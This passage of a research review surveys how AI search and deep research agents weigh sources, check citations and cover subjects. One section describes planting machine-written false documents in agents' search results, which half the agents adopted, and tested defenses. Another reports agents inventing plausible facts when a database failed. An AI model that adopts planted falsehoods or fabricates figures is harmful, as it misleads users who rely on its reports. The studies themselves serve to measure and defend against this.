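Models did best when one treatment was clearly better and worst when the reviewers had called the effect uncertain, an answer the models rarely chose. One question that all 24 models got wrong was whether infections were more or less common when people exposed to COVID-19 at school took daily tests and kept attending than when they isolated for ten days. The only study found no significant difference, but many schools lacked test data for staff and the confidence interval was wide, so the reviewers judged the effect uncertain. DeepSeek V3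 answered "no difference" without mentioning either problem, treating the study's failure to find a difference as evidence that there was none.

Accuracy also fell as the reviewers' GRADE rating of the evidence fell. Polzak and colleagues conclude that models lack skepticism toward weak studies. They report that DeepSeek V3 was right 92% of the time when each study, taken alone, supported the review's answer, but only 41% of the time when none did. That comparison is partly circular, because DeepSeek V3 judged what each study supported. If it misread every study, the question went into the 41% group.

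Telling the models to consider each study's design, population and level of evidence improved the five weakest models but lowered DeepSeek V3's performance by nearly 20%. The instructions also required the models to summarize each article and answer from the summaries, so lost detail may explain some of the decline.

Longer inputs generally reduced accuracy, except in models with more than 100 billion parameters. The number of studies had no clear effect, and no model reached 60% accuracy even on questions with a single study. The best models usually did better with full articles than with abstracts alone (DeepSeek R1 gained 4.8 points), while most of the weakest did worse. A strong model may gain more from reading a few studies in full than from many abstracts.

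### Later tests of weighing

In *MedMeta* (2026), Ha, Favre and Portet gave models the abstracts behind 81 meta-analyses and asked them to write the conclusions. A panel of language models graded the results from 0 to 5, and the best score was 3.17. When the researchers reversed the claims in every abstract, all the models wrote false conclusions, with average scores of about 1. This shows how closely models follow their sources. It doesn't test how well they choose between sources, because no true abstract remained and a model could have detected the problem only by trusting its memory over everything it had read.

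Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) tested two much newer models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* Each question gave a biological hypothesis, such as that a certain drug reduces the activity of a certain gene in one type of cancer cell. The models read up to 16 results from related experiments and estimated the probability that the hypothesis was true. In random pairs of one true and one false hypothesis, the models gave the true one a higher probability about three-quarters of the time. But their Brier scores were not significantly better than the score for answering 50% every time.

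The main problem was that the models' probabilities were too low. Half of the hypotheses were true by design, and the models may have started from a lower rate. Telling them to start from 50% improved their calibration modestly but made them worse at ranking the hypotheses.

Igoe and colleagues also measured how much each new result changed a model's odds. A change from 50% to 80%, for example, multiplies the odds by 4. If the actual odds that the hypothesis is true only double after such a change, the model has overreacted. The models tended to overreact. They also gave too much weight to broad summaries of the whole genome, which were only indirectly relevant to the hypothesis, and too little to results from other drugs that work in the same way.

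Training helped. A much smaller open-weight model, trained on these questions with a reward for accurate probabilities, ranked a true hypothesis above a false one up to 82% of the time and was far better calibrated. When the researchers left one of the three biological fields out of training, the model's calibration carried over to that field, but its ability to rank hypotheses did not. Training a general research tool this way could therefore require examples from many fields.

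Models seem to do better when someone asks them directly about a study's quality. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), GPT-5 models came closest to the experts' appraisals of research on microbes and cancer. Vowels and Cummins (2026) point out in *Kurate* that scientific search systems find relevant papers but generally don't assess the quality of their evidence. Their system compares a paper with its trial registration and protocol, and links each judgment to a passage in the documents. A research tool could add a similar step between searching and writing, much as systematic reviewers judge risk of bias.

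Without such a step, models may rely on rougher signs of quality. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering* (2025) reports that they tend to prefer answers backed by better-cited studies. Citation counts can mislead, because weak studies are sometimes widely cited and strong new ones may have no citations yet.

### One false document in a research task

Zhu and colleagues tested how easily agents accept false sources during a full research task. They invented a false conclusion for each of 100 tasks from a standard benchmark, had a language model write documents supporting it, and added those documents to the agents' search results. For a question about simulating catalysts in an electric field, for example, the documents described a nonexistent feature of a chemistry program and included the claim that 92% of research groups in the area already used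 it.

The researchers tested seven configurations: two open-source agent systems, each with three language models, and Gemini Deep Research. They counted only reports that endorsed the false conclusion, not those that merely mentioned it. No reports from the six open-source configurations endorsed it when there were no false documents, but an average of 54.7% did when a single false document was available.

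The next table shows how the documents' apparent source and style affected adoption. In these tests, the researchers supplied up to three false documents per task.

| False documents | Open-source agents (average) | Gemini Deep Research |
|---|---|---|
| Papers from high-authority institutions | 61.0% | 54% |
| Papers from medium-authority institutions | 57.7% | 46% |
| Papers from low-authority institutions | 46.2% | 8% |
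| Blogs from high-authority institutions | 53.0% | 41% |
| News articles from high-authority institutions | 44.0% | 34% |
| Social media posts from high-authority institutions | 37.5% | 28% |

Authority here meant only the apparent publisher, such as the invented "MIT Quantum Simulation Center" or a forum for enthusiasts. Gemini Deep Research usually rejected low-authority sources, but the open-source agents accepted their claims almost half the time. Academic-style papers were also more persuasive than posts, but they were much longer, so length and detail may account for part of the difference.

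Agents adopted the false conclusion about as often when the documents came first in the search results (66.2% of reports) as when they came last (64.5%). Timing mattered much more than rank. Agents adopted the conclusion in 40.5% of reports when the documents appeared in the first search, 44.2% when they could appear in later searches, and 85.5% when they arrived just before the agent wrote its report. An agent that meets a false claim early has time to find evidence against it or drop it from its notes.

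The overall rate conceals the difference between choosing and weighing. It is the product of two shares:

$$\text{adoption rate} = \text{share of tasks with a false document retrieved} \times \text{share of those tasks with its claim adopted}$$

In the agent system WebThinker, the language model Intern-S1-Pro retrieved a false document in 72% of tasks and adopted its claim in 76% of those, or 55% of all tasks. With Qwen3.5-397B, the same system retrieved a false document in 98% of tasks and adopted its claim in 51% of those, or 50% of all tasks. The overall rates were similar because Qwen3.5-397B was worse at avoiding false documents but better at rejecting them.

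### Can many true sources outvote a false one?

In this experiment, one false document was often enough to determine the agents' conclusion, even though they could also search for genuine sources. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, many accurate and independent sources should outvote a single false one.

Adding more false documents made little difference to the open-source agents, whose average adoption rate was 54.7% with one, 61.0% with three and 58.3% with five. If the agents had been counting sources for and against the claim, five false documents should have persuaded them much more often than one. They might also have recognized the extra documents as repetition, since all of them made the same claims with the same figures. By contrast, Gemini Deep Research's adoption rate rose from 27% with one document to 54% with three, then leveled off.

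Zhu and colleagues varied only the number of false documents, from zero to five, so the results don't show whether an agent with 50 genuine sources would resist false ones better than an agent with 10.

Even a large number of genuine sources may not address a particular claim. Pages about catalysts would not mention a software feature that nobody had invented yet, so an agent could read 50 accurate ones and still have only one source on that feature, the false one. True sources are more likely to outweigh a claim that many of them address, such as that vitamin D prevents colds. To test this, researchers could keep one false document fixed and vary the number of true ones, using pages that contradict the false claim in some runs and pages that don't mention it in others.

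### Verification before and after writing

Zhu and colleagues tried two defenses on DeerFlow, the other open-source system. The first added instructions to the user's question before the research began, telling the agent to treat retrieved information as unverified, support important claims with primary or independent sources, and qualify or omit anything it could not confirm. The second used another agent to check the finished report. This agent searched for evidence on each important claim, then kept, corrected, qualified or removed the claim.

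| Defense | Reports adopting the false conclusion (range across three models) |
|---|---|
| None | 60% to 76% |
| Instructions before research | 37% to 57% |
| Checking after writing | 20% to 58% |
| Both | 15% to 62% |

Both defenses helped every model, but combining them was not always better than using one alone. With Intern-S1-Pro, adoption was 62% with both, compared with 57% for the instructions alone and 58% for the later check alone. The checking agent searched the same collection, including the false documents, so it may have found them again and taken them as confirmation. This could easily happen on the real web, where a false page remains available to whoever checks the report.

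The failures are surprising because the same three models had recognized every false document before the experiment. The researchers had five models with web search, including these three, examine each document, and kept only those that all five judged misleading. The models could therefore identify a false document when asked to examine it alone, but often accepted its claim when writing a report. Checking each important source as the agent reads it, before its claims enter the notes, might work better than either defense, but the researchers did not test this.

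### Choosing the right page for a news question

In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six commercial chatbots with web search on 2,100 multiple-choice questions. They generated the questions over 14 days in February 2026 from new BBC articles in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Each question asked for a specific detail, such as a number, a place or the words of a quotation. The chatbots answered 88.1% correctly on average, and the best, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 95.6%. Turning off search reduced accuracy on the US and Canadian questions by 31 to 46 percentage points.

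The researchers sorted the 1,497 errors by cause.

| Cause | Errors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Found no adequate source | 581 | 38.8% |
| Used a related source with different details | 490 | 32.7% |
| Misread the right source | 49 | 3.3% |
| Other mistakes in using evidence | 240 | 16.0% |
| Badly formatted answer | 137 | 9.2% |

Failures to find the right source thus outnumbered misreadings of it by more than 20 to 1. The "other mistakes" include overriding the evidence with the model's own reasoning, attributing a fact to the wrong person and confusing dates. The exact split is uncertain because three language models assigned the causes, and all three agreed on only 54.5% of the errors. But the gap between the largest categories and misreading is too wide for their disagreement to matter much.

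Accuracy was lowest in Hindi, at 79%, compared with 89% to 91% in the other languages. The chatbots often answered Hindi questions from English pages on the same subject. For example, a BBC Hindi article put the Indian share of the world's merchant sailors at 7%, while English sources gave 10% to 12%. A chatbot that accurately reported an English source's figure would therefore get the question wrong. The chatbots may have used English sources more often because they searched from servers in the United States.

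These questions required very little weighing of sources, because the right article contained the answer. The small number of misreadings therefore doesn't show that the chatbots could judge between conflicting studies. The multiple-choice format also helped them. In a one-day comparison, their accuracy was 16 to 17 points lower without answer options.

The chatbots were also vulnerable to mistakes in the question. Suzgun and colleagues altered a detail in some questions about US and Canadian news, for instance by attributing a figure to the wrong organization. Four chatbots' accuracy fell from 88–96% to 19–70%. GPT-5 accepted the false premise 64% of the time. A user who misremembers a fact may therefore send a tool looking for sources that seem to confirm the error.

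### From finding a source to using it

Returning more search results doesn't guarantee that an agent will use the right one. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly gave two open-weight agents a wrong answer as a hint, then let them search. Returning 20 results per search instead of five raised the recall of pages containing the answer by 8.6 points, but accuracy rose by only 0.5 points, with a confidence interval from −5.0 to 6.0.

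In a smaller test with about 25 questions, the researchers placed a page containing the answer at the top of the first search results, but the agents often didn't open it. Putting the passage with the answer directly into the model's input worked much better. Compared with an unhelpful passage, it raised accuracy by 51 points for one agent and 22 for the other. Even so, the agent with the smaller gain ran out of steps while still searching in 19 of 51 runs, leaving those questions unanswered.

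Agents that find a good systematic review can avoid much of the work of weighing sources, because the reviewers have already done it. *EvidenceAgentBench* (Gumus, 2026) tested four open-weight agents on 65 questions from Cochrane reviews published between July and October 2026. The agents could search for these reviews. Among runs that produced an answer, 2.3% failed when the agent read the review, and 29.8% failed when the agent never retrieved it. Even on the same question, agents scored much higher when they read the review than when they didn't, which suggests the gap isn't only due to reviews being harder to find for harder questions. In one failed run, the agent read a 2020 review and ignored a notice that newer reviews had replaced it.

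In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026) tested eight frontier models and deep research agents on questions from Cochrane reviews while blocking access to the reviews. They scored each conclusion from 0 to 1 for correctness and completeness combined, and the best system scored 0.337. The score partly understates performance, because true statements that the review didn't support counted against the agent. Consumer tools that could access the reviews scored higher, but still only 0.361 to 0.522.

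In Gumus's test, 114 of the 639 answers (18%) from agents that had read the review still stated the result more firmly than the evidence justified. A typical answer said that a treatment "makes little or no difference" when the evidence was of low certainty and supported only "may make little or no difference". Physicians have not yet checked the scoring rules, and Gumus leaves open whether a plain statement of no difference deserves a penalty. In most cases where the wording did not match the evidence, the answer gave an acceptable level of certainty elsewhere, but a hurried reader would be most likely to remember the sentence that left it out.

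## Tests of complete AI research reports

Researchers rarely measure the accuracy of whole research reports, because each report makes many claims, some of them disputed. Most check whether the cited pages support the claims, and some score how much of the subject a report covers, or how balanced and confident it sounds. The choice of measure affects the results. In one test, citations supported the claims much less often when agents could search more, while in others more searching made reports more complete.

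### Three checks on each citation

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) at the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers had 14 language models search the web and write cited reports. Their program split each report into sentences and paired each sentence with its citations. If a passage had a citation only at the end, the program applied that citation to all the uncited sentences before it.

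Three checks then tested, for each pair, whether the link opened, whether the page was on the same topic as the sentence, and whether the page supported the specific facts. A language model judged the second and third. In the third check, a sentence passed if the page supported it or was consistent with it, and failed if the page contradicted it, left it out or made it uncertain. The researchers reviewed 50 to 100 of these judgments by hand to calibrate the language model. The table shows six of the models tested.

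| Model | Working links | Relevant pages | Citation support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Citations in these reports nearly always lead to a live page on the right subject. If the page doesn't support the claim, a reader would find out only by reading it.

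The third check, which the paper calls factual accuracy, measures citation support, because the judge compared each sentence only with the cited page. The sample may also be smaller than the 130 research questions the paper reports. The models' success rates in producing a cited report include 96.7% and 83.3%, which match 29 and 25 successes out of 30 but no whole number out of 130.

Links were less reliable in an earlier group of tools. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) counted a link as invented if it didn't open and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy. Two deep research agents invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for eight models with ordinary web search. But Google's agent supplied nearly three-quarters of the agents' links and invented 13.3% of its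 own. OpenAI's agent invented 3.5%, a lower rate than six of the eight models with ordinary search, although it cited far more pages than any of those eight.

When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for testing links, the share of dead links fell below 1% for each model. Citations that don't support their claims are harder to fix, because a person or model has to read the cited page and compare it with the claim.

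### Raising the limit from 2 tool calls to 150

Onweller and colleagues also tested whether more searching improves citation support. They varied the maximum number of tool calls that two of the models could make. Each call might run a search or open a page.

| Maximum tool calls | Citation support, GPT-5.4 | Citation support, Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
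| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

At every setting, more than 92% of the links worked and more than 92% of the pages were relevant. Citation support fell by an average of about 42 percentage points, which the paper reports as 42%. It fell by 62 points for GPT-5.4, a relative decline of 79%, and by 22 points for Claude, a relative decline of 28%.

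Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload, meaning that models confuse facts more often as sources accumulate. This is plausible, since distractors also worsen models' performance in simpler tests, but the experiment has several weaknesses.

The paper doesn't give the number of reports or citations at each setting, and some of the percentages could come from very few. Claude's 80.0% at two calls could be 4 out of 5, and GPT-5.4's 78.6% could be 11 out of 14. A 95% confidence interval for 4 out of 5 runs from about 28% to 99%, which includes every other figure in Claude's column. Claude's decline is fairly steady, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but it would be much more convincing with the counts. GPT-5.4's decline is harder to attribute to chance. The interval for 11 out of 14 runs from about 49% to 95%, well above the last figure, 16.7%. That figure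 must come from a larger sample, because 99.2% of the links worked at that setting, which requires at least 118 checks.

The results of the study's two tests are also hard to reconcile. In the main test, the leading commercial models used between 73 and 211 tool calls, yet GPT-5.4's citation support was 47.7%, higher than in the second test at any limit above two calls. Something other than the number of calls must have affected the results, perhaps the choice of questions.

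The reports probably changed too. An agent with two calls can do little more than run one search and open one page, so its report is likely to restate that page. With 150 calls, it can compare many pages and draw conclusions that none of them contains. Suppose a report cites five trials to say that three of them found fewer colds among people taking vitamin D. Together, the five pages support the claim, but the program checks them one at a time, so the claim could fail all five checks.

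The rule for citations at the end of a passage makes this worse. If a paragraph has six sentences followed by four citations, the program checks each sentence against each cited page, which makes 24 checks. Even if every sentence is fully supported by one of the four pages, only 6 of the 24 checks may pass, a score of 25%. This may have affected GPT-5.4 in particular. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *FS-Researcher* that GPT-5.4's predecessor, GPT-5, tends to put several citations at the end of a paragraph, and they attribute its low citation score in their test to this habit.

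Finally, the number of supported claims can rise even as their share falls. If GPT-5.4's reports had 14 checks at two calls, 11 passed and 3 failed. At ten calls, its relevance score of 99.0% requires at least 96 checks, of which about 44 would have passed and 52 failed. A user who verifies every claim might prefer the ten-call reports because they contain four times as many supported claims, but a user who verifies none would be much worse off with them.

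The experiment is good evidence that GPT-5.4's individual citations became less reliable as the limit rose, but weak evidence that its reports became less accurate. In a fairer test, researchers would request reports of the same length at every setting, check each sentence against all its cited pages together, and have experts judge the accuracy of a sample of claims.

### How support gets lost between reading and writing

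If more searching does weaken citation support, the cause may be how agents pass information to one another. In tests of three open-source systems on 20 research tasks, Hirsch and colleagues compared what each agent wrote with what it had received, then traced unsupported sentences in the final report back to the agent that introduced the problem. The table shows the share of sampled sentences in which each agent made a mistake, and the citation support of the finished reports.

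| | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher, summarizing one page at a time | – | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Searcher, summarizing all results of a search | 62.0% | – | – |
| Researcher, writing notes | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Reporter, writing chapters | – | 61.6% | – |
| Orchestrator, assembling the report | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |
| Citation support in the finished report | 58.7% | 28.5% | 7.1% |

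Agents that summarized one page at a time made the fewest mistakes. Those that combined several pages or notes made many more, which suggests that merging sources tends to produce claims the sources don't support. The agents also used different language models, and some of the weakest results came from small ones, so merging may not explain the whole difference.

In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in the final report began with the orchestrator. About 70% of the orchestrator's errors involved only the citations. Its notes supported what it wrote, but it dropped some or all of the citations it needed, or relied on a note that had none. In the other 30%, the notes didn't support what it wrote. In MS-Agent, 99% of the orchestrator's errors involved only the citations. By contrast, in TrajectoryKit, which used a small model throughout, unsupported content caused 95% of the errors in the reports, often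 because the orchestrator had attached an invented statistic to a real source.

The same citation score can therefore reflect careless bookkeeping in one system and fabrication in another, and the test by Onweller and colleagues can't separate the two. An agent with more sources has more citations to track, so bookkeeping errors could explain much of the decline they measured. Hirsch and colleagues didn't vary the number of sources, so their study doesn't test this explanation.

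Fabrication also appears in commercial tools. The Decoder's *AI research agents would rather make up facts* describes how the AI team at Oppo, a phone maker, analyzed about 1,000 reports. Nearly 20% of the errors involved plausible but invented content. One system claimed that an investment fund had returned exactly 30.2% a year over 20 years, a figure that isn't public. When a system couldn't get into a database it had planned to use, it tended to invent material instead of changing its plan.

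Hirsch and colleagues tried two simple fixes on AI-Q. They told the orchestrator not to use information without a citation and, separately, replaced the researcher's notes with the original snippets from the cited pages. Each fix raised citation support from 64.5% to about 70% without lowering the report's quality score. The standard errors were three to four points, so part of the gain could be due to chance.

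Reading more of each source can also help a model describe it correctly. In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026), showing a small model more text from each retrieved source raised its citation support from 45% to 58%. Replacing the retrieved sources with ideal ones didn't raise it further. But the model cited only about 40% of the evidence it should have found. Showing it more text per source couldn't fix that, and it needed a better search to cover the subject.

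### One-sided answers and confident wording

*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) examined balance and wording as well as citations. It tested nine public AI search and deep research tools on 303 questions in August 2025. Of these, 168 were debate questions with a built-in slant, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" The other 135 came from experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology.

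A language model split each answer into statements and scored it in several ways:

- **One-sided.** An answer to a debate question is one-sided unless it has at least one statement for and one against the view in the question.
- **Overconfident.** An answer is overconfident if it is one-sided and its wording also gets the top score for confidence, 5 out of 5.
- **Unsupported statements.** This is the share of relevant statements that none of the listed sources supports.
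- **Citation accuracy.** This is the share of citations whose page supports the statement, which is close to what Onweller and colleagues measured.

The table compares five deep research tools with GPT-5's ordinary search mode.

| Tool | Sources listed | One-sided | Overconfident | Unsupported statements | Citation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, ordinary search | 13.5 | 69.7% | 16.4% | 58.9% | 31.4% |
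| GPT-5, deep research | 18.3 | 54.7% | 15.2% | 12.5% | 79.1% |
| You.com, deep research | 57.2 | 63.1% | 19.6% | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Gemini, deep research | 33.2 | 80.1% | 11.2% | 53.6% | 50.3% |
| Perplexity, deep research | 7.7 | 63.1% | 5.6% | 97.5% | 58.0% |
| Copilot, Think Deeper | 3.6 | 94.8% | 0.0% | 90.2% | 62.1% |

*DeepTRACE*, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, concludes that deep research modes reduce overconfidence but stay highly one-sided. The reduction in overconfidence varies widely between tools. Perplexity's ordinary search gave one-sided answers to more than 83% of the debate questions and used very confident wording more than 90% of the time, so the 5.6% overconfidence rate for its deep research mode is a large drop. GPT-5's rate fell only from 16.4% to 15.2%, a difference of about two answers out of 168.

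That small improvement in GPT-5's score came only from having fewer one-sided answers, not from more cautious wording. Among its one-sided answers, the proportion with the most confident wording was about 24% in ordinary search and 28% in deep research mode (the overconfident share divided by the one-sided share).

The "overconfident" label also has little to do with calibration, because the researchers didn't check whether the answers were right. A firm, one-sided answer to "Why is smoking harmful?" would count as overconfident even though it is correct, while a firm, wrong answer wouldn't if it included one opposing statement. Copilot had a perfect score for overconfidence while giving one-sided answers to 95% of the debate questions, but that score doesn't measure how often its stated confidence was justified.

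The slant in the questions may also have made the tools look less balanced than they would be in other uses. When the researchers asked GPT-5's deep research mode why bottled water should be banned, it mostly gave reasons for a ban, and when they asked why it should not be, it mostly gave reasons against one. Some users who ask such questions might want only one side, but someone who didn't notice the slant in their own question could mistake the answer for a balanced review. Neutral wording might have produced more balanced answers, but none of the debate questions were neutral.

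Listing more sources didn't reliably mean that statements were better supported. You.com listed by far the most sources but left two-thirds of them uncited, and three-quarters of its relevant statements had no support from any listed source. GPT-5's deep research mode listed more sources than its ordinary search, and its statements were much better supported. More research therefore doesn't always weaken citations, though the two modes probably differ in much more than the amount of searching.

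Some of the figures may be unreliable. The judge's decisions on support correlated at only 0.62 with human decisions. Perplexity's results are also hard to reconcile. Its citation accuracy implies about three or four supported citations in an average answer, but its share of unsupported statements implies only one supported relevant statement in every six answers.

### Tests in which more searching helped

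Citation support doesn't measure what a report leaves out, so a two-sentence report with two sound citations would score 100%. On tests of completeness, reports generally score higher when the AI searches more, at least up to a point.

Zhu, Xu and colleagues built a system in which one agent collects sources and notes and another writes the report from them. They ran the first agent for 3, 5 or 10 rounds on each of ten research tasks. Going from 3 rounds to 5 added an average of about 12 sources, and going from 5 to 10 added about 5 more. With each increase, an AI judge gave the reports higher scores for comprehensiveness, insight and following instructions. Readability peaked at 5 rounds and fell slightly at 10 because the reports became denser and more technical.

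More sources may not explain all of the improvement, because the agent also reviewed its notes for errors, gaps and conflicts at the end of each round. In one task, a comparison of insurance companies, the second five rounds added only 5 sources (from 54 to 59) but 23 notes (from 75 to 98). Much of the extra work therefore went into comparing sources the agent already had. The scores also don't show whether the longer reports were more accurate.

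The same system did well on questions with checkable answers. On 100 difficult search questions, GPT-5 answered 68.0% correctly in this system and 54.9% with OpenAI's own search setup. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved from 43.9% to 55.0%. The system changed the models' whole method of working, so these gains can't be credited to extra searching alone. But they show that a long investigation needn't make an agent less accurate.

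Choosing searches well can matter more than making many of them. *Dr.Credit* (2026) describes a training method that rewards an agent for the research steps that uncover useful evidence. With a limit of eight steps, the agent's reports scored 67.7 out of 100. An agent trained by a standard method scored at most 66.4, with a limit of twelve steps. *Marco DeepResearch* (2026) warns that an agent simply given more steps often builds on its early mistakes, and adds checks on candidate answers to prevent this. Yu and colleagues describe another danger they call goal drifting, in which the agent pays more attention to side details as material accumulates and loses track of what the user asked.

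*DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests how well more recent models cover a subject. The researchers used Wikipedia to map the topics related to a subject and the links between them, then asked agents to write a report on it. An AI judge checked each report for about 300 specific points that the agent had not seen. The score combines how many of the main topics a report covers with how deeply it covers them.

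| System | Coverage score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, with web search | 57.0% |
| Grok 4.5, with web search | 51.0% |
| o3 Deep Research | 49.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with web search | 47.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, with web search | 45.5% |

Even the best system left out much of the expected material. OpenAI's o3 Deep Research, a much older system, covered slightly more than GPT-5.6 Sol with ordinary web search, which suggests a research process designed for long reports can partly make up for a weaker model. Huang and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 to build the tasks, which might have favored another Claude model. When they rebuilt ten of the tasks with a different company's model, Claude Opus 5 still came first, but its lead over Grok 4.5 shrank from 5.6 points to 2.6.

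A larger corpus did not guarantee better coverage. Qwen3.8 Max scored 36.5% when it searched the web with its own tools and 47.9% in the researchers' framework, which could search only a fixed copy of English Wikipedia. The comparison favors Wikipedia because the expected points came from it, and the research process also differed. Still, in the experiments on corpus size, a small collection also did well when it matched the questions.

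*DRBench Pro* doesn't check whether claims are true or whether citations support them. A report that covered 57% of the expected points could still contain many errors, so these scores can't show whether citation support has improved since GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

### Do readers prefer more citations?

Few readers check every citation in a long report, so the number of citations may itself affect how much they trust it.

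*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected more than 12,000 votes between March and May 2025. Members of the public asked their own questions, saw answers from two unnamed AI search tools and chose the one they preferred. Longer answers and answers with more citations tended to win. One Perplexity model won 63.9% of its contests when it retrieved a large amount of search material and 57.6% when it retrieved a medium amount, though a similar comparison for GPT-4o found no significant difference.

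To test whether citations had to support an answer's claims to help it win, the researchers had a language model compare each claim with its cited page in about 800 conversations. They then estimated how the number of supporting, irrelevant and contradicting citations affected an answer's odds of winning. Each additional unit of supporting citations on the study's standardized scale raised the odds by about 33%, and each additional unit of irrelevant citations raised them by about 31%. Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

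Voters thus seemed to reward irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones. Many of the irrelevant citations were to pages that covered a related subject or differed slightly from the claim, so a quick look might not have revealed the problem. But the study only found a correlation. Longer answers have room for more citations of every kind, and voters may have liked something else about them, such as extra detail. To isolate the effect, researchers could show people the same text with different numbers of citations, some of them irrelevant, and ask how much they trust it.

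A later study of scientific questions found the opposite preference. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) analyzed 12,249 choices between pairs of AI answers, made by 102 researchers who had access to the cited sources. Both answers in a pair drew on the same retrieved documents. After adjustment for length and content, an answer with one standard deviation more citations than its rival was 3.5 percentage points less likely to be chosen. An answer that spread its citations over a wider range of sources, also by one standard deviation, was 1.8 points more likely to be chosen. A smaller set of 169 choices by people with doctoral-level training showed the same pattern.

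Three differences between the studies could explain the conflict. Researchers may be better than the public at recognizing unnecessary citations, and scientific questions may need different answers than everyday ones. The second study also adjusted for differences in content, which may have removed some of the advantage that citations seemed to have in the first.

These preferences can influence the tools because AI companies use such choices to train their models. Training on the public's votes could teach a model to add citations whether or not they support the text, while training on the researchers' votes would encourage it to use fewer citations but a wider range of sources. Companies often use language models in place of human voters. Hou and colleagues tested four such models and found that they favored a wide range of sources more strongly than the researchers did, although none of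 the four could open the sources.

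## Filtering sources by viewpoint or credibility rating

A research tool can cite a wide range of sources only if its filters allow them. A tool studying vitamin D and colds might filter by method, accepting only trials that compared the vitamin with a placebo. It might accept only publishers with a high credibility rating, which is a rating organization's score meant to show how trustworthy a publisher is. Or it might filter by viewpoint, excluding publishers that are hostile to supplements.

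Ideological filtering means including or excluding sources by viewpoint, whether on purpose or as a side effect of another rule. Unintended filtering is harder to notice. A credibility rule would filter by viewpoint if raters marked down one side's outlets more than their errors justified. A rule about method could do the same if researchers with one outlook tended to use the excluded method.

### How a filter changes the balance of evidence

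Suppose that out of 100 equally sound studies, 50 find that vitamin D prevents colds and 50 do not. A filter keeps 90% of the first group and 30% of the second, which leaves 45 studies that find an effect and 15 that don't. The evidence was evenly split, but 75% of the remaining studies find an effect.

The next table shows the effect of searching more widely with the same filter. The interval is the standard 95% confidence interval for a share, calculated as if the remaining studies were a random sample.

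| Studies available | Kept, effect found | Kept, no effect found | Share finding an effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 45 | 15 | 75% | 64% to 86% |
| 1,000 | 450 | 150 | 75% | 72% to 78% |
| 10,000 | 4,500 | 1,500 | 75% | 74% to 76% |

Searching more widely only narrows the interval, which never contains the true share of 50%. If *a* studies find an effect and *b* do not, and the filter keeps a fraction *k<sub>a</sub>* of the first group and *k<sub>b</sub>* of the second, the ratio between the groups after filtering is

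$$\frac{a'}{b'} = \frac{a}{b} \times \frac{k_a}{k_b}$$

Here the filter multiplies the ratio by 0.9/0.3 = 3, however many studies there are. If only a quarter of the studies had found an effect, a ratio of 1 to 3, the filtered evidence would have looked evenly split. A second filter that also tripled the ratio would turn the original even split into 9 to 1, so 90% of the remaining studies would have found an effect.

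Journals that prefer positive results distort the record in the same way, but a tool's designers can record what their filter removes. Suppose the filter keeps 90% of one group of sources and 30% of the other, leaving 45 and 15. Anyone who knows those rates can recover the original counts by dividing 45 by 0.9 and 15 by 0.3, which gives 50 in each group.

A fair filter can produce a lopsided result. If the 35 rejected studies that found no effect had all used doses too low to work, the remaining 60 would be a better guide than the original 100. A filter's fairness depends on whether its reason for excluding a study affects that study's reliability. A rule about method is the easiest to check, because someone can apply it with the results hidden. A rule about viewpoint almost by definition requires seeing the results, because a source's viewpoint often shows in its conclusions.

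### Do credibility ratings agree?

*Current engagement with unreliable sites from web search driven by navigational search* describes the methods of two organizations that supply many of the ratings researchers use. The company NewsGuard scores news sites out of 100 on nine criteria, such as whether a site publishes false content, corrects its errors and separates news from opinion. A score below 60 counts as unreliable. Media Bias/Fact Check rates factual reporting on a 10-point scale. Higher scores are worse, and a score of 7 or more counts as low factual reporting.

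*High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023) compared six sets of ratings that together cover 11,520 sites. Correlations between pairs of sets ranged from 0.32 to 0.86. After the researchers estimated the missing ratings, a single underlying score accounted for 68% of the variation in the ratings. The table shows some of the original ratings, rescaled to run from 0 (worst) to 1 (best).

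| Outlet | Media Bias/Fact Check | Ad Fontes Media | Professional fact-checkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 0.83 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Fox News | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.48 |
| Common Dreams | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| Raw Story | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.10 |
| Breitbart | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.18 |

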